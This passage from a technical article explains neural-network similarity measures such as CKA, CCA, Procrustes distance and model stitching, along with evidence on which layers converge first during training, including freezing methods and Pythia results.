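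Their second objection applies regardless of the number of inputs. Gradient descent on a linear model learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching one direction changes what the next layer learns first. Kornblith and colleagues also found that networks from different seeds have similar largest directions of variation. The amount of variation along each direction, which CCA discards, is therefore consistent between networks and affects training. They concluded that a score should ignore rotations, reflections and a rescaling of the whole layer, but not a separate rescaling of each neuron. A score that ignored both rotations and separate rescalings would ignore every invertible linear map, because any such map can be made by applying a rotation or reflection, rescaling each coordinate, and then applying another rotation or reflection.

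### Comparing pairs of inputs

CKA measures how similar the representations of different inputs are within each of two layers, then compares the two sets of similarities. Neuroscientists had already used this approach to compare brain areas, individuals and species.

1. Center the columns of X and Y.
2. Compute K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Both are n × n matrices, whatever the widths of the layers. The entry Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of the first layer's activations for inputs i and j. It is large when the two inputs move the neurons away from their means in the same way, and negative when they move them in opposite ways.
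3. Multiply each entry of K by the matching entry of L, and add up the products.
4. Divide by the overall sizes of the two matrices:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

The CKA score is the cosine of the angle between K and L, with each matrix treated as one long list of numbers, and it lies between 0 and 1. Rotating the first layer's activations leaves K unchanged, since (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. Doubling all of them multiplies K by 4, which cancels in the division. Doubling only one neuron's activations changes K and usually changes the score.

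The numerator also equals the sum of the squared entries of YᵀX, which contains the dot product of every neuron in one layer with every neuron in the other. This gives a second formula,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. Software can use whichever version needs the smaller matrices. Statisticians have known this quantity since 1976 as the RV coefficient.

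The kernel is the similarity function in step 2. Using the dot product gives linear CKA, which is what "CKA" means below unless stated otherwise. A common alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two inputs' activations. A small σ makes the score depend mostly on which inputs are very close together. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance and found that the two kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments.

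### CKA as CCA weighted by variance

A third formula shows how CKA relates to CCA. Let uᵢ be the directions of greatest variation in the first layer, each a list of n values scaled to length 1, and let λᵢ be the squared singular value for each, which is proportional to its variance. Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same quantities for the second layer. The mean squared canonical correlation is

Σ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / p,

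where the sum covers every pair of directions and p is the width of the smaller layer. Linear CKA is

Σ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / √(Σ λᵢ² · Σ μⱼ²).

CCA and CKA both add up the squared overlaps between directions, but CKA multiplies each overlap by the variances of the two directions. SVCCA and PWCCA are also meant to reduce the influence of weak directions. CKA does so symmetrically, without using a cutoff or computing the directions.

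In the example from the previous section, the two neurons' activations were 3a and b at the early checkpoint and 3a and c at the late one, where a, b and c are uncorrelated patterns over four inputs. The table shows the first rows of K and L, which compare input 1 with each of the four inputs.

| Checkpoint | With input 1 | With input 2 | With input 3 | With input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (K) | 10 | 8 | −8 | −10 |
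| Late (L) | 10 | 8 | −10 | −8 |

Pattern a contributes 9 or −9 to every entry, and the weaker pattern adds or subtracts 1. Over all 16 entries, the products of matching entries sum to 1,296, and the squares sum to 1,312 for each matrix. CKA is therefore 1,296/1,312, or about 0.99, even though one of the layer's two directions has been replaced. The squared singular values are 36 and 4, so the shared direction contributes 36 × 36 = 1,296, while the weaker one would have contributed only 4 × 4 = 16 if it had been kept. Because CKA squares these values, a direction with a ninth of the variance gets 1/81 of the weight.

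If the large pattern had changed instead, so that the late neurons were 3c and b, CKA would be 16/1312, or about 0.01. Mean CCA is 0.5 in both cases.

### Matching layers across ten networks

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a simple test for similarity scores. They trained ten 10-layer image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different initial weights. For each layer of one network, they found the layer of another with the highest similarity score and counted the match as correct if both layers were in the same position. They left out the output layer, which left nine candidates, so guessing would succeed about 11 per cent of the time.

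Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 11.1 per cent for PWCCA and at most 15.1 per cent for SVCCA. No other truncation threshold for SVCCA revealed the layer structure. Linear regression, which measures how much of one layer's variance a linear fit from the other explains, scored 45.4 per cent. CKA without the division in step 4 scored only 22.2 per cent, so the normalization matters as much as the comparison of inputs.

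They repeated the test on ten Transformers trained to translate English into German, using 75,804 tokens as reference inputs. Each encoder, the part that reads the English sentence, has 12 sublayers, so guessing would succeed about 8 per cent of the time. Every score did far better. The table gives the percentage of correct matches at two of the four places where they recorded activations: after the network rescales each neuron on the way into a sublayer, and after it adds the sublayer's output to the residual stream.

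| Score | Image classifiers | Transformers, after rescaling | Transformers, residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 87.8 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 86.9 | 84.7 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 88.9 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 83.7 | 36.9 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 95.6 | 73.6 |
| RBF CKA, σ = 0.4 of the median distance | 99.1 | 96.5 | 98.1 |

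In the residual stream, where many studies of language models record activations, linear CKA did worse than all three versions of CCA. Its large advantage in the first column was therefore specific to one kind of image classifier. Unlike the layers of a Transformer, the layers of those classifiers differ in width. A wider layer correlates more strongly by chance with any other layer, which may have caused CCA to match many layers incorrectly.

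The rescaling step also shows the drawback of CCA's invariance. CCA gives identical scores before and after the step, while linear CKA's accuracy rose from 78.6 to 95.6 per cent. Only CKA showed that attention sublayers there resemble each other more than they resemble feed-forward ones.

The test assumes that layers in the same position should be the most similar. That is plausible for networks with the same architecture and data, but a score can do better on the test by ignoring differences between seeds, some of which affect what the networks do.

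### Outliers and unused neurons

The same weighting that helps CKA match layers also makes it easy to distort. For example, suppose two layers have one neuron each, with activations b = (1, −1, 1, −1) and c = (1, −1, −1, 1) on four inputs. These are uncorrelated, so CKA is 0. If both neurons output 10 on a fifth input, the centered activations become (−1, −3, −1, −3, 8) and (−1, −3, −3, −1, 8). With one neuron per layer, CKA is the squared correlation, which is now (80/84)², or 0.91, so a single unusual input makes two unrelated layers look almost the same. CCA has the same problem here, giving a correlation of 0.95. Language models routinely produce such outliers, for example on the first tokens that de Varda and colleagues left out.

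CKA can also change when the network's behaviour does not. Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations 3a and b, and we add a third with activations 10c and outgoing weights of zero. The network's output stays the same, but the new neuron has ten times as much variance as the other two together, so the CKA between the original and enlarged layers is only 0.09. Adding the same large unused pattern to two unrelated layers pushes their CKA toward 1.

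Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied such manipulations in trained networks and found that in many cases they could easily change the CKA value without substantially changing what the models did. One weakness is that moving a subset of the inputs together in activation space can change the score. In a study of checkpoints, the main danger is an accidental change in the score rather than deliberate manipulation. A large activation pattern can appear or disappear for reasons unrelated to the ability under study, and a sudden change in CKA at that step would be easy to mistake for a change in the ability.

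### Scores that rise by chance

The third problem is that unrelated layers can have a high CKA when there are few inputs and many neurons. CCA has the same problem, but more severely. An input's dot product with itself is always positive and grows with the number of neurons, so in a wide layer of random numbers, the diagonal of K is much larger than the other entries. For two such layers, both K matrices look like multiples of the identity matrix, so their CKA is high.

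Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give a formula for the approximate score of two unrelated random matrices. If both have p neurons and n inputs, it simplifies to

p / (p + n + 1).

Chance alone gives a score of about 0.55 with 768 neurons and 627 sentences, as in the earlier Pythia example, and about 0.07 with the same number of neurons and 10,000 inputs. Neurons in real layers correlate with one another, so a layer behaves as if it had fewer neurons, and its chance score is usually lower than the formula's value.

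The debiased estimator, which Kornblith and colleagues added in an updated version of their paper, removes most of this effect. It sets the diagonals of K and L to zero and adjusts the centering to suit. For two different inputs i and j, the adjusted entry is

K̃ᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − (rᵢ + rⱼ)/(n − 2) + t/((n − 1)(n − 2)),

where rᵢ is the sum of row i and t is the sum of the whole matrix, both taken after the diagonal is set to zero. The rest of the calculation is the same, except that the score can now fall below zero.

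Murphy and colleagues compared a random matrix of 1,024 inputs by 1,024 neurons with other random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 neurons. Standard CKA rose steeply as the second matrix widened (the formula gives 0.07 at 10 neurons and 0.71 at 250,000), while debiased CKA stayed near zero. They then compared an image classifier with brain scans of people who had looked at the same 720 pictures. Shuffling the scans so that they no longer matched the pictures hardly changed standard CKA. Debiased CKA was slightly positive for the matched scans and zero for the shuffled ones, and only debiased CKA showed that early visual areas resemble the classifier's early layers.

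In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) extend shuffling to any similarity score. They shuffle the rows of one activation matrix 200 times and compute the score each time. They then take the value τ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the real score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if s is below τ. For example, if τ is 0.56, a raw score of 0.78 becomes 0.5.

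They also correct for choosing the best match. Many studies compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. Deeper networks offer more pairs, so their highest score is larger by chance. In simulations with random layers, the maximum CKA was higher for networks with 128 layers than for those with two. The correction applies each shuffle to all the layers at once, records the maximum, and uses those maxima to set τ. Correcting each pair separately does not remove the inflation.

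Both corrections change the published result that the representations of language models and image models become more alike as the models become more capable. Gröger and colleagues repeated that analysis with 204 pairs of models and 1,024 captioned images. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 after calibration when they instead measured similarity by the average overlap between each input's ten nearest neighbours in the two representations. The overlap expected by chance is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, whatever the width of the layers.

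Checkpoints from one run all have the same width and depth, so these biases distort comparisons between them less than comparisons between different models. Some bias remains because the number of directions a layer uses can change during training, and the chance score changes with it. Shuffling requires interchangeable inputs, which tokens from the same sentence are not, so a study that uses one row per token should keep each sentence together when shuffling.

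### Tests with a known answer

The layer-matching test shows only whether a score can be used to find the same layer in another network. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) argue that a score should also be sensitive, responding to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific, not responding to changes that don't. They tested CKA, PWCCA and an older measure, orthogonal Procrustes distance.

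Procrustes distance measures how closely one layer fits another after the best possible rotation or reflection. Center both layers and scale each so that its squared entries add up to 1. The distance is then the smallest value of ‖Y − XQ‖² over all rotations and reflections Q, which equals

2 − 2‖XᵀY‖₊,

where ‖·‖₊ is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. The distance runs from 0 for a perfect fit to 2. If the layers differ in width, adding neurons that always output zero to the narrower one makes the rotation possible. The 2023 survey by Klabunde and colleagues notes that allowing Q only to reorder neurons turns the same formula into a one-to-one matching distance.

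In the worked example, the nuclear norm is 36/40 = 0.9, so the distance is 0.2. The nuclear norm can also serve as a similarity score, and here it equals pattern a's share of the variance. The table compares the scores when either the small or the large direction changes.

| Score | b replaced by c | 3a replaced by 3c |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SVCCA, 90 per cent variance threshold | 1.00 | 0.00 |
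| PWCCA, weighted by the early layer | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Linear CKA | 0.99 | 0.01 |

For the specificity test, Ding and colleagues used pairs of BERT language models that differed only in their random seed. By PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was farther from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer in its own model, so changing the seed had a larger effect than changing the depth. CKA distinguished the other model's layer 7 from layers only three positions away, while Procrustes distance did so only at a gap of four or five layers.

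The sensitivity test removed directions from BERT's last layer, starting with the one of least variance, and trained a linear probe to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The damage counted as detected once the distance from the intact layer exceeded the usual distance between two seeds.

| Measure | Directions removed before detection | Probe accuracy by then (80 per cent at the start) |
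|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55 per cent | 75 per cent |
| Procrustes distance | About 85 per cent | 70 per cent |
| CKA | 97 per cent | 63 per cent |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the probe had lost more than half its advantage over chance before CKA detected the damage. During training, CKA can therefore level off while a layer is still acquiring useful information in its weaker directions.

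Ding and colleagues then built larger tests of whether pairs of representations that a measure places further apart also differ more in what they can do. They used rank correlations to compare the ordering of pairs by distance with their ordering by difference in ability. A rank correlation is 1 when the two orderings agree completely.

| What varied between the language models | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
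|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer, sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and number of directions removed, sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed, accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Both seeds, accuracy on sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Both seeds, accuracy on sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The test in the third row weakens the case against PWCCA. Its 100 models started from the same pretrained network and scored about equally on ordinary examples, but their accuracy on misleading sentence pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent. PWCCA tracked these differences best, even though the researchers recorded activations only on ordinary sentences. Some of the variation between seeds that counted against PWCCA in the specificity test therefore reflected real differences between the models.

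Ding and colleagues recommend Procrustes distance because it never does much worse than the other measures. Its average on the language tests is 0.58, only slightly higher than 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA, and in the last two rows no measure reliably predicts behaviour on unusual inputs. Ding and colleagues attribute its consistency to how it treats singular values. CCA ignores them, Procrustes distance depends on the squared differences between them, and CKA depends on their fourth powers, which lets the largest dominate.

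### The ReSi benchmark

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, tested 24 measures on image, language and graph networks. Two of their six tests check whether a measure tracks differences in accuracy or in individual predictions between networks with different seeds. Three use groups of networks that the researchers trained differently on purpose:

- with correct or randomized labels;
- with or without a shortcut, an artificial feature in the data that gives away the answer;
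- with more or less augmentation, meaning altered copies of the training examples.

A good measure should give higher similarity scores to networks from the same group than to networks from different groups. The sixth test checks whether similarity falls as two layers of one network get farther apart.

No measure was best overall, and CKA ranked first for language models but eighth for image models and eleventh for graph networks. Jaccard similarity did best on images. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) defines it as the number of an input's nearest neighbours that appear in both representations, divided by the number that appear in either, averaged over the inputs. Procrustes distance was consistently in the top half, while SVCCA did not stand out.

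CKA had the best average score but still did poorly on some tests. On a sentiment task with BERT, its correlation with differences in accuracy was −0.06, and it scored only 0.38 out of 1 at separating models that relied on the shortcut to different degrees. It scored 1 on the same kind of separation test with ResNet18, a common image classifier.

How the data is prepared also matters. Klabunde and colleagues tested two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they first scale each layer to the same overall size. In the BERT example, the scaled version scored 0.49 at separating models trained on correct labels from models trained on random ones, and the unscaled version scored 0.86. The overall size of the activations evidently reflected how the model had been trained, and scaling removed that information.

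These results apply only indirectly to checkpoints, because five of the six tests compare finished classifiers at their last hidden layer, and none compares different moments in one training run. A high ranking in ReSi is a reason to try a measure, but weak evidence that the measure will show when an earlier layer learned something.

### Model stitching

Model stitching tests directly whether one network can use another's representation. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced it for image classifiers in 2015. To compare two checkpoints at a given layer, a researcher takes the early checkpoint up to that layer and the late checkpoint from there on, and joins them with a new layer, usually a linear one. The researcher trains only the new layer on the original task, then compares the combined network's accuracy with the late checkpoint's own. Similar accuracy means the early checkpoint's representation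 already contains what the late checkpoint's remaining layers need, in a form that a linear map can extract.

In the worked example, no weighted sum of 3a and b produces c. The stitched network will therefore fail if the rest of the late network relies on c and work perfectly if it uses only 3a, although CKA is 0.99 in both cases. Stitching also handles the large unused neuron from the earlier example, because the new layer can give it a weight of zero. Linear regression fits a similar map, but its objective is to reproduce every neuron in proportion to its variance, whereas stitching reproduces only what improves performance on the task.

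Stitching requires training a new layer for every pair, and a flexible layer may do some of the task itself. Stitching from an untrained network shows how much the new layer can achieve alone. The result also depends on direction, since a late layer may supply everything an early checkpoint needs even if the reverse isn't true. Success shows that the first representation is sufficient for the second network on that task, but not that the two representations are the same.

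### What a careful checkpoint comparison reports

A study that tracks a layer through training should report more than one similarity measure, because differences between the measures show what is changing. If the layer's CKA with its final checkpoint levels off early while Procrustes similarity and CCA keep rising, its highest-variance directions have settled and its lower-variance ones are still changing. If CKA drops suddenly at one step, plotting the largest singular values and recalculating CKA without the most extreme inputs will show whether one dominant direction or a few outliers caused the drop.

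Each curve also needs reference levels. Shuffling the inputs shows the score expected by chance. Because shuffling breaks the match between inputs, it also removes the similarity that untrained networks already have, so the untrained network is needed as a separate baseline. Kornblith and colleagues found much lower CKA between trained and untrained image classifiers than between separately trained ones. If other runs are available, the usual distance between runs with different seeds helps show whether a change between two checkpoints is large.

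As with CCA, the inputs should far outnumber the neurons, and the debiased estimator is a sensible default even then. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) tested how many images give stable scores between models. Linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images, but an RBF kernel with a small σ of 0.2 needed 30,000, because it depends on fine details that vary from image to image. If memory is limited, researchers can use the version of CKA described in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), which processes the inputs in small batches. It sets the diagonals to zero because small batches would otherwise inflate the score. Repeating the calculation on random subsets of the inputs shows how much the curve varies.

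Finally, a claim about what a layer does needs a test of behaviour, such as stitching or a probe. When Kornblith and colleagues made an image classifier eight times deeper, CKA showed that more than half its layers closely resembled the last one. They then trained a linear classifier on each layer and found that accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, which supported the conclusion that the later layers added little. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) notes that high CKA between two layers shows that they preserve a similar geometry, but does not establish that the second merely copies the first.

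## Which layers reach their final form first

A similarity score can show whether a network's layers develop at the same pace. In 2017, Raghu and colleagues found that layers near the input settle first, a pattern known as bottom-up convergence. Several research groups have tried to save computation by training the lower layers only until they settle. Later studies found the same order in recurrent networks and language models, but the pattern may partly result from how researchers measure it.

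### Comparing every layer with every final layer

The basic plot is a grid of similarity scores for each checkpoint, with a row for each layer of the checkpoint and a column for each layer of the final network. The diagonal compares each layer with its own final version, so every score on it ends at 1. If the lower layers' scores approach 1 before the upper layers' do, the network is settling from the bottom up.

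Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to draw these grids for a convolutional network and a residual network, both trained on CIFAR-10. A residual network has skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. In both networks, layers closer to the input generally reached their final representations sooner, except for the top layers. The top layers are probably an exception because once a network classifies most images correctly, its ten category scores must already resemble the final ones, even if the layers below are still changing.

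Some patterns in the grids reflect the architecture rather than learning. Batch normalization rescales each channel, a change that CCA ignores, so each normalization layer looks almost identical to the layer before it. In the residual network, the skip connections make layers resemble earlier ones, which produces stripes.

Raghu and colleagues also saw lower layers settle first in a stacked LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, trained on the Penn Treebank text collection. Morcos and colleagues repeated the test in 2018 with LSTMs trained on Penn Treebank and the larger WikiText-2. Projection-weighted CCA showed a clear bottom-up order on both. It showed a similar order in a deeper LSTM, but that result changed noticeably when they averaged the correlations without weights. Cosine and Euclidean distances also showed the bottom-up order, but less clearly.

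### Why lower layers may only look settled

A low layer can resemble its final version before training begins. For example, the first layer of the image classifiers in the 2018 paper has 64 filters, and each computes a weighted sum of 27 numbers, from a 3 × 3 patch in three colours. Before the nonlinear function, the outputs of 64 random filters can almost certainly be combined to give any weighted sum of those 27 numbers. The same is true of the trained filters, unless training has made many of them redundant. If each grid position is treated as a separate input, CCA would then find 27 correlations of 1 between the untrained and trained layers, which training could not raise. The nonlinear function and SVCCA's truncation lower the score, but the shared input still keeps it above zero.

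If s₀ is the untrained checkpoint's score and sₜ is the score at step t, the share of the remaining distance that the layer has covered is

(sₜ − s₀) / (1 − s₀).

Suppose a low layer's similarity to its final form rises from 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means identical, while a high layer's rises from 0.2 to 0.7. The low layer is closer to its final form, but it has covered 50 per cent of its initial distance, compared with 62.5 per cent for the high layer.

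Comparing activations also favours the lower layers because a layer's activations depend on its own weights and those of every layer below it. Even if all the weights approached their final values at the same pace, the upper layers' activations could lag behind, because they would combine the remaining errors from all the layers below.

A layer can stop changing without being close to its final form. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Egeria*, used projection-weighted CCA to compare the layers of ResNet-56, a residual network, with those of a fully trained version. The first group of layers was stable from about epoch 50 to epoch 90. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, the layers moved closer to their final state, then levelled off until the next drop at epoch 150. Someone measuring only how fast the layers were changing could therefore have concluded at epoch 90 that the first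 group had finished, even though it was still some distance from its final state.

### Evidence from the weights

Comparing weights avoids the accumulation of errors from lower layers. *Separation of time scales and direct computation of weights in deep neural networks* (2017) measured the Euclidean distance between each layer's weights and their values at the end of a short run. The first layer converged fastest on all three datasets, but the layers above it did not always converge in order. On MNIST, the second layer was slightly slower than the dense layer above it, which the paper links to the second layer's larger number of parameters. Raw distances depend on the number and size of a layer's weights, so they allow only a rough comparison between layers.

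A small distance to the final weights is also ambiguous, because it doesn't show why a layer stopped moving. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) reviews several accounts of bottom-up convergence and notes that some contradict each other. Shallow layers stay closer to their initial weights than deep layers do. They may stop moving because they have reached a good solution, or because the gradients that reach them have become too small to move them.

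In *Which Layer Is Learning Faster?*, Chen and colleagues (2023) favour the view that shallow layers do learn faster than deeper ones. They found that shallow layers settle in flatter regions of the loss, where gradients are more stable and predictive, so each step makes more reliable progress.

How fast a layer learns also depends on the training settings. In a layer followed by normalization, doubling all the weights leaves the output unchanged, so the size of an update matters only relative to the size of the weights. *On the Weight Dynamics of Deep Normalized Networks* (2023) studies the resulting effective learning rate. This rate can differ greatly between layers at the start of training, so some early differences in pace may come from the initial weights rather than from what each layer has to learn. The paper proves that under a constant learning rate the ratios between layers' effective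 learning rates converge to 1, but layers with equal rates can still progress at different speeds.

### Freeze Training

If lower layers finish early, training them to the end wastes computation. Raghu and colleagues therefore proposed Freeze Training, which stops updating the layers one by one from the bottom. In the convolutional network, they froze layer i of L after a fraction i/L of the run, so the fifth of ten layers would stop halfway through. In the residual network, they froze whole blocks on a similar schedule.

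The order matters for the saving because backpropagation works from the output down to the input. *SlimFit* (2023) illustrates this with three linear layers. Leaving out the constant offsets, they compute y₁ = xW₁, y₂ = y₁W₂ and y₃ = y₂W₃. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to yᵢ. Once g₃ is known, the backward pass needs five matrix products:

1. ∂L/∂W₃ = y₂ᵀg₃
2. g₂ = g₃W₃ᵀ
3. ∂L/∂W₂ = y₁ᵀg₂
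4. g₁ = g₂W₂ᵀ
5. ∂L/∂W₁ = xᵀg₁

| Frozen layers | Products still needed | Number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 5 | 5 |
| Middle layer only | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 4 |
| Bottom layer only | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| Bottom and middle layers | 1 | 1 |

Freezing only a middle layer saves little computation, because the gradient must still pass through it to reach the layers below. If every layer from the bottom up to some point is frozen, the backward pass can stop there. The forward pass must still run through the frozen layers, because the remaining layers need their outputs.

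Brock, Lim and colleagues (2017), in *FreezeOut*, give a formula for the computation saved by freezing layers during training. They assume that a layer's backward pass takes as much computation as its forward pass. If all layers need equal computation and train for an average fraction t of the run, the saving is (1 − t)/2. With ten layers, the Freeze Training schedule gives t = 0.55 and a saving of 22.5 per cent. The saving rises to 30 per cent if the backward pass is counted as twice the computation of the forward pass, since it has about two matrix products per layer and the forward pass has one.

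Raghu and colleagues found that Freeze Training also appeared to improve accuracy on new images, averaged over ten runs. They compare the effect to early stopping, with a different stopping point for each layer. But they report results only for freezing from the bottom up, so the improvement could come from training fewer weights late in the run rather than from freezing the layers that had settled.

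### Later methods and current use

Later results were less consistent. Brock and colleagues smoothly lowered each layer's learning rate to zero, earlier for lower layers, and then froze the layer. On CIFAR images, this made Wide ResNets train 20 per cent faster without loss of accuracy. DenseNets, in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers, trained up to 20 per cent faster, but their test error rose by as much as 3 per cent in relative terms. VGG, which has no skip connections, did not benefit.

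Freezing a layer also tests whether it has finished training, since freezing a finished layer should not reduce the final accuracy. When Wang and colleagues froze groups of layers in ResNet-56 at epoch 20 or 50, accuracy fell by up to nearly 2 per cent. Evidently, a layer that looks stable by epoch 50 can still need further training, particularly after the learning rate drops.

Their system, Egeria, therefore decides during training when to freeze each layer. It compares activations with those of a compressed recent snapshot, because the final network doesn't exist yet. It freezes the lowest active layers when the difference stops changing, and can unfreeze them when the learning rate falls. Wang and colleagues report that Egeria trained seven vision and language models 19 to 43 per cent faster without losing accuracy.

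*AutoFreeze* (2021) uses gradients instead. At regular intervals, it calculates how much the size of each layer's accumulated gradient has changed since the last check. Starting from the bottom, it freezes layers whose relative change is below a chosen percentile and stops at the first layer that doesn't meet this condition. The paper applies this method to fine-tuning BERT, where SVCCA also showed lower layers converging first. The baseline problem is especially serious in fine-tuning, because a pretrained model's lower layers may need to change very little for the new task. *SmartFRZ* (2024) replaces such rules with a trained predictor that takes the recent history of a layer's weights as input.

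Since frozen layers always produce the same output for the same input, a system could also store that output and skip their forward pass. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Potential of Layer Freezing for Efficient DNN Training*, found this harder than earlier papers had suggested. After the first residual block of ResNet50, the stored activations take up 21.3 times as much space as the original images. Image models are also usually trained on randomly flipped, cropped or recoloured copies, and applying the same changes to stored activations reduced accuracy. With compression and a new way of altering the activations, the researchers saved up to 24.4 per cent of the training computation without a considerable loss of accuracy.

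Practitioners now freeze layers mainly when adapting pretrained models. *DINO-MX* (2025), a framework for training vision models, freezes the first several layers of a pretrained model by default, because early layers capture general features that transfer well. Freezing does not seem to have become standard for training large models from scratch. *One LR Doesn’t Fit All* notes that such training typically uses the same learning rate for all layers. It proposes a separate rate for each layer and reports training up to 1.5 times faster on language models of up to 3 billion parameters.

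For continued pretraining, in which a finished language model trains on more text, *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow* (2026) recommends freezing the deep layers and training the shallow ones, the opposite of Freeze Training. It bases this on an analysis of what the layers of pretrained models do, not on the order in which they converged in the original run, so that order is a poor guide to which layers should change later.

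### Layer convergence in Pythia

In *Tending Towards Stability*, Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024) tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, to find out why small language models often get worse late in pretraining. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, the MLP, which processes each token separately. For each checkpoint they used, including the untrained model at step 0, they recorded what each part added to the residual stream on the last training batch. They then used linear CKA to compare this with what the same part added at the final checkpoint.

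The largest model approached its final state much sooner than the smaller ones. The table gives the average CKA across layers after 20 per cent of training, or about 28,600 steps.

| Model | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million and 160 million parameters | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Earlier layers converged faster at every model size. The large models converged faster on average because more of their later layers also converged early, whereas the small models' later layers reached their final state only near the end of training.

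Model size may not be the only cause, because the 70-million-parameter model's learning rate was about six times that of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The ResNet-56 results suggest that a higher rate can keep a representation changing for longer. Width could also matter, because the standard form of CKA gives wider layers higher scores by chance. This effect would be negligible if CKA were computed over all of the batch's roughly two million tokens, but over a single sequence of 2,048 tokens, unrelated random activations would score about 0.20 at the smallest model's width and 0.56 at the largest's.

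Diehl Martinez and colleagues also looked for a link with effective rank, which measures how evenly a weight matrix uses its available directions. To calculate it, they divide the singular values by their sum to get shares pₖ, and then compute

exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ).

The effective rank is 10 if ten singular values are equal and the rest are zero, and 1 if only one is nonzero. Dividing it by the layer's internal width makes models of different sizes comparable. The researchers counted a layer as converging early if its CKA reached 0.45 within the first 10 per cent of training, and checked whether those layers also had a high effective rank.

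For attention weights, the correlation between the two was 1.00 in the smallest model and 0.73 in the largest. For MLP weights, it was 0.63 and 0.11 respectively. The perfect correlation is based on only six layers, and both classifications depend on chosen thresholds. Diehl Martinez and colleagues describe the link as purely correlational and leave open whether raising a layer's rank would make it converge faster.

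### When a representation settles before accuracy does

A network can keep improving after its representation has largely stopped changing. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained Transformers on seven kinds of question about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The training data identified each city only by an arbitrary number and never gave its coordinates. To answer reliably, a model had to learn the cities' relative positions from the answers in its training data.

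In one model Park describes, trained on the angle questions, the city representations started out random. While the loss was still on a plateau, nearby cities began to cluster, and then a map-like arrangement formed as the loss fell. A linear probe's ability to recover the coordinates rose shortly before the model's accuracy did. The representations were essentially fixed within about the first 15 per cent of training, but the loss kept falling and accuracy kept rising.

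One explanation is that the model formed its map early and learned to calculate with it during the rest of training. That would fit a bottom-up order, with the map in lower layers and the calculation in higher ones, but Park's timing result doesn't show which layers the later improvement took place in.

Park's finding that the map settles early seems to conflict with Morcos and colleagues' finding that some directions kept changing after performance levelled off. But Park's evidence comes from a probe for coordinates and from plots of only the main directions of variation. Park also points out that a linear probe reveals only what researchers look for, and found that models trained on different tasks differed substantially in directions the probe did not use. Those directions could have kept changing after the map settled. Comparing the full activations at each checkpoint with the final ones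 would show whether they did.

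## Whether separate training runs arrive at the same representation

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed usually end with about the same accuracy. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) asked in *Convergent Learning* whether such runs also learn the same features. This matters for studies of saved checkpoints because a finding from one run may not hold for another.

Li and colleagues trained four versions of AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers, on ImageNet from different initial weights. Each classified between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent of the validation images correctly. For each neuron in one network, they then found the neuron in the same layer of another network whose activations correlated with it most strongly. In the first layer, the best matches had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. Average correlations were highest in the first layer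 and lowest in the fourth. They concluded that the networks share a core of features but that each also learns some rarer features that another may lack.

If a neuron has no good match in another network, that network may still represent the same feature across several neurons. One network might use six neurons to represent faces and another five, so one-to-one matching would leave one neuron unmatched even if both sets captured the same information. Li and colleagues found evidence that networks share small subspaces but divide them among neurons differently.

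### Networks that generalize and networks that memorize

Morcos and colleagues (2018) trained five CIFAR-10 classifiers on the correct labels and five on one shared set of randomly shuffled labels, which they could learn only by memorizing the images. Both groups reached almost zero training loss. The researchers then measured the distance between each pair of networks, defined as 1 minus the projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) score.

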